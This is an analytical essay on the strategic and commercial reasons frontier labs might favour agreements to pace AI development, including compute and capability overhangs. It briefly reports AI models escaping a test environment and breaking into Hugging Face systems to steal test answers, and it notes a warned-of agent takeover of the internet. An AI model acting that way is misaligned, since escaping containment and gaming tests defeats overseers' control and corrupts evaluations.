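# Strategic reasons for leading AI labs to favour agreements to slow down

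## What a pacing agreement is, and what the labs have endorsed

A pacing agreement is a voluntary or legal arrangement in which several frontier labs limit how fast they make their AI models more capable, without stopping work on them. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models; the best-known American ones in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Between July and November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for pacing, and those of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the idea. Their stated reason was safety. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the methods for understanding and controlling such systems were not keeping up.

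The same companies compete to sell these models, and investors value them on the expectation that they will continue to do so. In late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A slower race could cost such companies a great deal, but it could also suit them, and critics were quick to suggest that it did. Whether it would hurt or help them depends partly on what kind of slowing the labs have in mind.

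### Pacing, pausing, slowing alone and delaying a release

Under a pacing agreement, labs would still build more capable models, but later than they otherwise would, or after passing more checks. A pause would completely stop the training of more capable models for some period. Campaigners asked for a pause in an open letter in 2023, and by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force one by law (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

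A lab can also slow down by itself. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch story, reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and that Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next frontier model by six weeks. OpenAI said that the suspension hurt its competitive position. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that keep going. An agreement reduces or removes this disadvantage by putting every party under the same limit.

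Delaying a release affects only what customers can use. In the summer of 2026, export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A delay like this doesn't prevent a lab from training its next model or using the unreleased one in its research, so the lab can lose revenue without slowing its progress on capabilities.

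### The staff statement of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The damage was small, but the incident alarmed people inside and outside the labs and gave the debate over pacing much of its urgency.

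On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026); the number of signatories later reached 1,386. They write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, so industry and government may need "the option to buy time". But competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down unilaterally, and nobody has the technical or governance tools to coordinate a slowdown across the whole frontier. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

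They do not ask any lab to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reads this as a request to prepare mechanisms for later coordination, and endorses it on those terms. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support.

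The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names several senior signatories: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. But signatories' comments show how little they had settled. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, preferred that the labs design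 the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, a position somewhat at odds with petitioning the government.

So the statement is strong evidence that many people inside the labs want a way to slow AI development, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it. Their signatures also don't commit their employers to anything.

### Amodei's September essay and the endorsements

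OpenAI was already appealing for a slower race by 9 September, when Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Three days later Amodei put forward a detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Earlier calls to slow down had made little sense to him, he wrote, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.)

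Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the pace. The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried less about the harm it did than about the same misbehaviour in more capable systems. He thought that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had been its own.

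His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
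2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Government would have to help, partly because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, so far as they can verify compliance.

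Only the coordination in the second and third steps could amount to a pacing agreement. Embedded evaluators make a limit on speed verifiable but don't impose one. Without them, a lab would find it hard to trust a rival's promise to go slower.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarises the several levels of ambition Amodei described for the global step. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, and compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. He also said democracies could slow down only so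 much without China, because Chinese projects would overtake American labs that slowed by more than their present lead.

Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped for perhaps an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. He also claimed that a coordinated strategy would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

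According to Berkowitz's timeline, three lab leaders endorsed the essay the day it appeared. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it was published. At half past twelve Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

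Musk and Hassabis endorsed only a general direction, but Altman went further over the next few days. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said that OpenAI would take them too, and said that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. He also accepted that the shift towards safety would involve trade-offs (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Like Amodei, he did not endorse a halt, and wrote that pacing is not stopping (reported in Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). None of the four named a number, a date or a quantity to limit.

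### Trump's rejection and the White House Accord

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. Asked at a golf tournament in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), also from the Associated Press, reports that he conceded a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted guardrails that would not sacrifice the country's lead, and proposed a meeting of the industry's leaders. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump and his allies treated the labs' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

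The meeting on 29 September produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI. Six executives signed it with him: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they accepted: a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment; an internal team should check that this monitoring works; an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again; and an independent board committee should oversee all of them and make sure the company fixes what they find. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually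 make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord is not a pacing agreement by the definition above, because a company could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. It is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally" binding. He suggested a committee to oversee the industry, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, found it unclear who its members would be or whether its decisions would have any force. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed the Accord and told reporters it was only "a start".

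### The proposals of November

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a federal law built on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit that rules out full recursive self-improvement, and it would pace the frontier. The speed limit addresses acceleration from AI systems taking over the work of building AI, whereas pacing covers the frontier as a whole. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Amodei means the five principles as a minimum, which would leave states free to go further and companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

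Amodei again refused to support a stop or a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers could build it safely. He still wanted both export controls on China and cooperation with it.

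OpenAI's position took shape over the same months and differs from Anthropic's mainly in what it would limit. Altman went through three proposals with employees that the industry had discussed, while The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. In a public post on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common ceilings on capability and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. He suggested basing the ceilings partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. 凤凰网's *监管风暴前夜，OpenAI首席科学家抛出重磅提议* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, adds that he named neither a starting level nor a starting date, and that he expected AI might begin to speed up its own development as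 early as 2027. It also reports that Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published one of their own. They proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as its confidence in safety and alignment grew. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate for the new level each time their models crossed a threshold. Altman and Brockman described no means of enforcement and, unlike Amodei, no role for government.

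A ceiling works like a speed limit if the parties raise it steadily. But if the safety milestone proves hard to reach, the ceiling stays where it is, and the agreement becomes a pause for any lab already at it. Rivals will also struggle to enforce a limit they cannot measure in each other's models, and Pachocki himself conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare between labs and misses much of what models gain from reasoning step by step.

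### Interest, knowledge and motive

On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their appeal would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or election-season manipulation. Regulatory capture means getting the state to write rules that serve the companies it is supposed to regulate.

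The accusation treats three separate claims as one: that a lab benefits from a policy, that its leaders know this, and that they support the policy for that reason.

Whether a lab would benefit from a pacing agreement depends on markets, costs and rivals, and it could benefit even if nobody there had noticed. Whether its leaders know this has to be judged from what they have read, written and said. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage, by which he claimed that a lab could avoid a loss, but not that it would gain. Altman and Brockman wrote that common standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind in competition. Both statements are some evidence, since they show executives thinking openly about their commercial position.

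Neither statement shows why they support pacing. Someone who fears losing control of AI would have reason to write those sentences, as would someone who fears losing market share, and the same person may well fear both. To establish the motive, one would have to know whether the lab would still argue for a limit that hurt it. Sacks's test does not settle this, because rivals would overtake a lab that slowed down alone, which gives it a reason not to do so whether or not it sincerely believes in the danger. The motive also does not determine whether pacing is a good idea. If recursive self-improvement is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, it remains so even if Anthropic stands to profit from slowing it.

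## What "overhang" means: computing power, unused capability and unreleased models

Several arguments about what a lab would gain or lose from a slower race depend on the idea of an "overhang", a stock of something usable that has built up faster than anyone is using it. The word can refer to computing power or to the abilities of AI models, and a slowdown can affect the two in opposite ways.

The compute overhang, also called hardware overhang, is the gap between the computing power available for training AI models and the amount that labs use, or that rules allow them to use. The capability overhang is the gap between what released models can do and what people and firms get them to do. The release gap is the difference in capability between a lab's strongest internal model and its strongest public one.

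| Gap | What has built up | What would use it up | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute overhang | Chips, with the power and buildings to run them | Larger training runs | Labs, and the cloud companies that rent chips to them |
| Capability overhang | Abilities of models already on offer | Customers who learn to use them, and better products built around them | Labs supply most of the models, but only users can put the abilities to work |
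| Release gap | Models that a lab has trained and kept inside | Release to the public | The lab, unless a government steps in |

A lab can decide on its own to start a bigger training run or release a model, but closing the capability overhang requires other people to change how they work, and the lab has to share the proceeds with whoever builds the products.

### From running copies to training bigger models

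The term was in use by October 2010, when Anders Sandberg described a talk he had given with Carl Shulman in his post *Why early singularities are softer*. They asked how much spare hardware there would be when someone built the first human-level AI. If the software is easy and hardware is the obstacle, the first such AI will need about the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have nothing left to run a second copy on, and further progress will have to wait for new hardware. If researchers instead lack some crucial insight for decades while computers keep getting cheaper, the hardware will be far better than one AI needs when the insight comes, and its builders can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. He concluded that the arrival of human-level AI would be gradual if it came early and abrupt if it came late.

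Even then, the idea supported two opposite policies for avoiding a late and abrupt arrival. One was to speed up work on the software. The other was "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", the long-running fall in the price of computing power. Sandberg thought both would be very hard.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes the speed of AI progress with a schematic equation:

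rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how weakly the system responds to that effort. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, because running more copies of a system, or running it faster, takes no new ideas. Bostrom also described a content overhang, meaning existing material, such as the internet, that a new AI could quickly absorb, and an algorithm overhang, meaning improvements designed in advance, which he thought less likely. He tentatively concluded that faster progress in hardware was undesirable, since it would bring advanced AI sooner and leave a larger hardware surplus when it arrived. He added that a surplus would help small projects compete with large ones, because being able to afford the biggest computers would matter less. A lab that leads because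 of its spending would therefore not want a surplus.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, doubted that such stocks would still be unused, and asked why a human-level AI that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching that level. The objection has held up well for content, since today's language models learn from web text from the start.

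It was only half right about hardware. Labs train models on huge numbers of chips, but a finished model needs far fewer to run. A reader's comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, an article by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's future, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and can run on about eight. On those figures, the training chips could later run about 1,250 copies. The comment adds that a model three times larger takes nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run, so the gap widens as models grow.

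AI Impacts replied that this use of "overhang" had become less common, though its older page, *Hardware overhang*, still defines the term by the hardware available to run powerful systems once the software exists. *Cruxes for overhang* defines it by how quickly leading labs could improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. It proposes measuring this in orders of magnitude.

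In the older sense of "overhang", a surplus goes unused until someone makes a discovery. In the newer sense, developers only need permission to use it, so a pacing agreement can create this kind of overhang by itself. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says that a moratorium on large training runs translates directly into a larger compute overhang. Because the double meaning caused confusion, *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggested separate terms for the surplus before and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans.

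### OpenAI's 2023 argument for arriving sooner

In 2023 OpenAI used the compute overhang as a reason to build AGI sooner. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman, says that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and take off slowly. Takeoff is the period in which AGI gives way to much more powerful systems. They expected an early arrival to lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage and disputes it at length.

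The argument assumes that a slow takeoff is safer because people can learn from experience how to control the systems. It also assumes that the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much spare hardware exists when it begins, and that this surplus keeps growing while AGI is delayed.

One commenter in the thread thought the last assumption was backwards. Labs in 2023 still had plenty of room to train on more chips, the commenter argued, so AGI that came very soon would come with a large overhang. Another replied that Altman presumably meant a delay of, say, ten years in the work itself, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. On that reading, the argument is a case against stopping research while chips improve, but it is much weaker against ten years of steady work in which labs use new hardware as it arrives.

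Altman later sought money to make more AI chips, and some in the thread took this as a sign that his overhang argument had been a rationalisation. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same charge, calling the argument an excuse. Making more chips clearly conflicts with the argument in the older sense of "overhang", since every extra chip could run extra copies. The conflict is less clear in the newer sense, because chips that labs fully use for training add nothing to the overhang. Even if Altman was insincere, the argument could still be sound.

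A better objection to the argument itself, from the same page, is that an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of fast AIs could soon follow. A data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human being uses about as much power as a large light bulb, which suggests that AI could become vastly more efficient. If so, keeping all the hardware in use would not keep takeoff slow. The labs gave a similar worry about recursive self-improvement as their reason for pacing in 2026.

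Altman argued for speed in his essay, but he also wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and that labs would probably need to coordinate a slowdown "at critical junctures". Such a limit would itself tend to create a compute overhang. The two positions are compatible if extra time is more useful during takeoff than before it, since it then makes sense to hurry early and slow down late. Altman's support for pacing in 2026 is therefore consistent with the essay if he thinks such a juncture has come.

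### OpenAI's 2026 definition, a gap in use

By January 2026 OpenAI was warning about a different kind of overhang, unused capability. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries are capturing from them at scale. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report from the same month, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and what a typical user does with them.

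The value people get from a model doesn't always match how much of its capability they use. A clerk can save an hour a day using only simple summaries, while a hobbyist can spend all night with the most advanced features and produce nothing that anyone would pay for. OpenAI's main measure is an indirect measure of use, which compares how much reasoning the model does for typical subscribers and for the heaviest users. The report acknowledges that this comparison does not show the limit of what the tools can do.

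People worried about the compute overhang because someone might use it up suddenly, whereas OpenAI complains that people are using up the capability overhang too slowly. OpenAI proposed wider access, training in AI skills and partnerships with governments, but did not suggest that models should improve more slowly. Slower improvement can also narrow the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argued in September that this would suit the labs because it would reduce their overhangs.

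People have used "overhang" to argue for both speed and delay. The two arguments are compatible because spare hardware and unused capability grow under different conditions. Spare hardware builds up when chip supply grows faster than AI development, while unused capability builds up when AI development moves faster than users adopt it. Slowing AI development while chip production continues therefore tends to increase spare hardware and reduce unused capability.

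### Four test cases

Idle chips are the most obvious example of a compute overhang, but they count only if a lab could train on them, which excludes chips that are broken or still waiting for a power connection. AI Impacts measures an overhang in factors of ten, and ordinary idle capacity is small by comparison. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe an example lab that uses 64% of its computing power for research into more capable models and leaves 7% idle. Using all the idle chips would increase the computing power for that research by only about a ninth.

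If a firm pays for a model that can write software and analyse data, but its staff use it only as a search engine, there is a capability overhang. There is no release gap, because the model is public, and there may be no compute overhang, because the lab's chips may be fully occupied. The size of the capability overhang is harder to determine. If the staff have no work that the stronger abilities would improve, those abilities go unused but no value is lost.

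A finished model that a lab holds back on safety grounds belongs to the release gap. It adds nothing to the capability overhang until its release, because that overhang includes only capability that customers have access to but don't use. Releasing the model narrows the release gap and probably widens the capability overhang, because users haven't yet learned what the new model can do. The lab may already be using a withheld model for its own research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest internal models can be safely released.

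The hardest case is a lab whose chips are all busy serving customers while an agreement caps its training. The lab has a compute overhang even though no chips are idle, because it could train on far more of them than the cap allows. Larsen and Dean's proposal would produce something close to this. In their example, research into more capable models falls from 64% of the lab's computing power to 19%, serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the idle share stays at 7%. If the cap were lifted, the lab could more than triple the computing power behind that research without buying any more chips.

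How quickly the lab could do so would depend on its contracts with customers, whether the chips suit training, and how much revenue it was willing to give up. Because the chips are earning money, the surplus has largely gone in financial terms, but the same chips could still contribute to a sudden jump in capability.

### What slowing down does to each gap

Slower development tends to shrink the capability overhang, because users have longer to learn what each model can do before a stronger one replaces it. But the overhang shrinks only if use grows faster than the abilities of released models. With Amodei's move from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", models might still improve faster than firms can reorganise their work, and the overhang would then keep growing, though more slowly. Adoption could also slow if customers waited for better models before investing in using them.

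An agreement may widen the compute overhang, depending on what it limits. If a lab's stock of chips doubles while the amount it may use for training stays the same, the surplus grows even if every new chip goes to serving customers. A shared ceiling on capability, such as the one Pachocki proposed, could have the same effect on a lab that had already reached it. AI Impacts notes that other ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive or slowing the spread of research ideas, don't leave this kind of surplus. Whether a surplus would later cause a jump in capability depends largely on whether the limit ended suddenly or gradually.

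A slowdown could widen or narrow the release gap, depending on which models it covers. Stricter safety checks on releases alone would widen it, because a lab could keep training stronger models and learning from them while its public models stayed the same. A limit that also covered internal models would keep the strongest of them from getting further ahead, and the public models could catch up as each new one passed its checks. But if the lab's best model failed those checks, the gap would remain however slowly the lab trained the next one.

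## Why unused capability could make a slowdown worth having

A lab could want a slower race for commercial reasons alone, if the extra time let it sell abilities that its models already have. Thompson, an analyst who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, made this case in September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first essay. He rejects the premise of the doomsday scenarios and trusts people to work things out. But he believes that safety concerns motivate the call for pacing, and adds that pacing "also happens to address several distinct problems faced by the frontier labs". Three months earlier, he had similarly argued that Anthropic genuinely believed in its safety mission, and that this belief conveniently gave the company licence to pursue goals that suited its business.

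He traces these problems to the overhangs that rapid improvement in models has created, and starts with the capability overhang. For that overhang to give a lab a reason to favour a pacing agreement, four things have to be true:

1. Released models can do a lot of valuable work that customers don't yet ask of them.
2. New models arrive so fast that labs and customers can't build properly on the ones they have.
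3. Given time to build, the labs would keep a good share of the proceeds, and would not lose them to software firms or to sellers of cheap models.
4. Rivals slow down too.

### How much capability goes unused

The main figures come from OpenAI's January report on the overhang. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. It compared only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, because they all have the same access to reasoning models and tools. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and nearly three times as many per message. So heavy users seem to send more than twice as many messages and ask for harder things. OpenAI's employees averaged fifteen times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, even though the count left out Codex,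 the company's coding agent. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

These figures show uneven use, but they less clearly show wasted value. Almost every product has some users who do far more with it than the median customer, and the ratio would still be sevenfold if the median subscriber had nothing harder to ask. The Enterprise figures also mean that 81% had tried data analysis at least once. OpenAI's evidence linking use to value is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would probably both use those features more and save more time.

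OpenAI's executives thought the obstacle was the way people work. Ronnie Chatterji, its chief economist, told a conference in February that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as a web search, or far too big, such as a billion-dollar problem. He called closing this gap "the biggest story in AI in 2026", according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). Sarah Friar, the finance chief, formed a similar view at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Estrada's *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing* (2026) reports that she found finance leaders already believed in AI, and that deployment depended on the return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. This supports Thompson's argument, because such obstacles take time to remove and a new model doesn't clean a firm's data.

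The technology analyst Benedict Evans has a less flattering explanation. He writes that OpenAI's talk of a gap looks like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit" (quoted in Willison, 2026), where product-market fit means having a product that enough people want. If people use a chatbot a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, more time won't necessarily give them ideas. Evans adds that at least 90% of users don't pay. He thinks OpenAI turned to advertising partly so it could give those users its most powerful models, hoping they would then use ChatGPT more. If he is right, OpenAI was counting on better models to create demand, and a slowdown would delay those models.

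His objection is more convincing about consumers than about businesses. In *Agents Over Bubbles* (Stratechery, March 2026), Thompson accepted that most people don't want to pay for AI, but argued that companies will pay for anything that makes their employees more productive. His optimism rested on agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out long tasks on their own. Far more people use chatbots than agents, but one person can direct many agents, so a few keen users can create enormous demand.

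This makes the unused capability of everyone else less important to a lab. If a small number of heavy customers will buy all the computing power it can offer, it gains little by teaching the median subscriber to do more. Thompson wrote in March that demand was already far above supply, and the figures that Estrada gives for OpenAI fit this:

| Year | Annual recurring revenue | Computing capacity | Revenue per gigawatt |
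|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts | $10 billion |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about 1.9 gigawatts | about $10.5 billion |

If chips limited OpenAI's sales in those years, wider use would have brought in little extra money unless the company had moved chips from research to customers. The figures don't prove that chips limited sales, since a company whose sales are growing for other reasons will also buy more chips.

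More recent evidence is indirect. In August 2026, Anthropic's customers were reportedly using lower-cost alternatives to its most powerful model (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO*, 2026). In *When will language models be good enough?*, the AI researcher Colin Raffel cites many reports that recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make useful coding agents when they have a good harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act on a task. These models come close to the best closed models of late 2025 and run on modest home computers.

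So a lot of work doesn't need the strongest model. Thompson could take this as a sign that existing models have a lot of unused capability, and Evans as a sign that most customers don't want more. They would disagree about whether better products could change those customers' minds, and counting tokens won't settle that.

### What fast turnover does to a product

Cuofano (2026), who writes a newsletter on business strategy, says that for most of the history of software, product teams could add features about as fast as the underlying technology improved. He argues that frontier AI ended this because its capability now doubles every six to twelve months. Releases also come in clusters. Siegler (2026) notes in *Inklings #025* that in the first week of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos, and Google and Meta released smaller models.

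An invented example shows how this could leave capability unused. A lab can build an assistant for handling insurance claims on its current model at a cost of 40, in any unit of money. The assistant earns 10 a month until the next model displaces it, so

profit = 10 × months until displacement − 40

The lab loses 10 if the next model arrives after three months, breaks even if it arrives after four, and gains 20 if it arrives after six. Customers are equally willing to pay in all three cases. But a lab that expects a new model every three months won't build the assistant, and the model's ability to handle claims will go unused.

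The example assumes that a new model makes the old product worthless, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose instead that the lab can adapt the assistant to each new model for 5. With a new model every three months, six months of sales bring in 60 against costs of 45, a profit of 15. If new models came every six months instead, the profit would rise only to 20.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows that a lab can sometimes adapt very quickly. Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to little fanfare. In December, Claude Code running on Opus 4.5 suddenly seemed able to do things that had never been possible, which Stratechery credits to changes in the harness rather than the model release. If a few weeks of work on the harness can add that much value, the labs don't need a slowdown to do it. Their customers may have a greater need for one, because retraining staff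 and reorganising a claims department take longer than updating a program.

Some investors in young companies would welcome slower turnover of models. During an earlier lull, the venture capital firm Balderton wrote that developers could at last expect the best models to stay much the same for more than a few months. It called this stability "gold for startups" because they could plan, build tools and test them without fearing that a better model would make the work obsolete overnight. This supports the claim that turnover discourages building, though Balderton describes benefits to startups, which may compete with the labs' own products.

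But Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on pacing worried some startups that buy from them, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup whose product doesn't quite work yet may be relying on the next model to fix it.

### Who would keep the proceeds

Thompson argues that when buyers can easily swap one supplier's part for another's, competition drives down the profit on that part. Profits go instead to whoever combines several parts into something rivals can't easily copy, as Apple does with its hardware and software. In March, Stratechery applied this argument to agents. Agents seemed to need a model and a harness built to fit each other, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which make both, stood to become much more profitable than people had expected.

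His best evidence was Microsoft, which had planned to treat models as interchangeable. It then launched a business software bundle at $99 per user per month, twice the price of its previous top bundle, and the main attraction was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Microsoft appeared to be conceding that it couldn't sell a good enough agent built on just any model.

By September Thompson had begun to waver. He had built his own harness, which was very difficult but possible, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told him that the dependence on Anthropic was temporary. Nadella described a single "multi-model harness" across Microsoft's products, which can run the company's own MAI models, those of OpenAI and Anthropic, or an open-weight model that a customer has tuned for itself. The State of AI, a publication on the industry, reports that Microsoft keeps the models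 replaceable by storing memory, context and skills outside them. Microsoft wants its results on internal tests to keep improving even after it removes any one model, and it sends work to MAI whenever MAI matches or beats the frontier alternative.

If this design succeeds, a slowdown could help Microsoft more than the labs. Microsoft would have more time to improve the software its customers depend on, and could still switch to whichever model offered the best terms.

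Nadella has an interest in saying that value will move to the harness. As Ojha points out in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, the harness consists of things that Microsoft already sells, such as permissions, company data and links to existing workflows. But Nadella isn't alone in doubting that the labs can keep their customers. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong writes that OpenAI had the best models and by far the most users in the summer of 2023, but that learning from those users did not let it pull further ahead. Extra time with customers may therefore be worth less to a lab than Thompson's argument requires.

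Cheap models limit the proceeds in another way. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, thinks the model will be good enough for many buyers, and argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A customer only needs to be able to threaten to switch. If that threat cut the insurance assistant's earnings from 10 a month to 6, six months of sales would bring in 36, and the lab would lose 4 despite the slower turnover. A slowdown might strengthen the threat by giving followers time to catch up.

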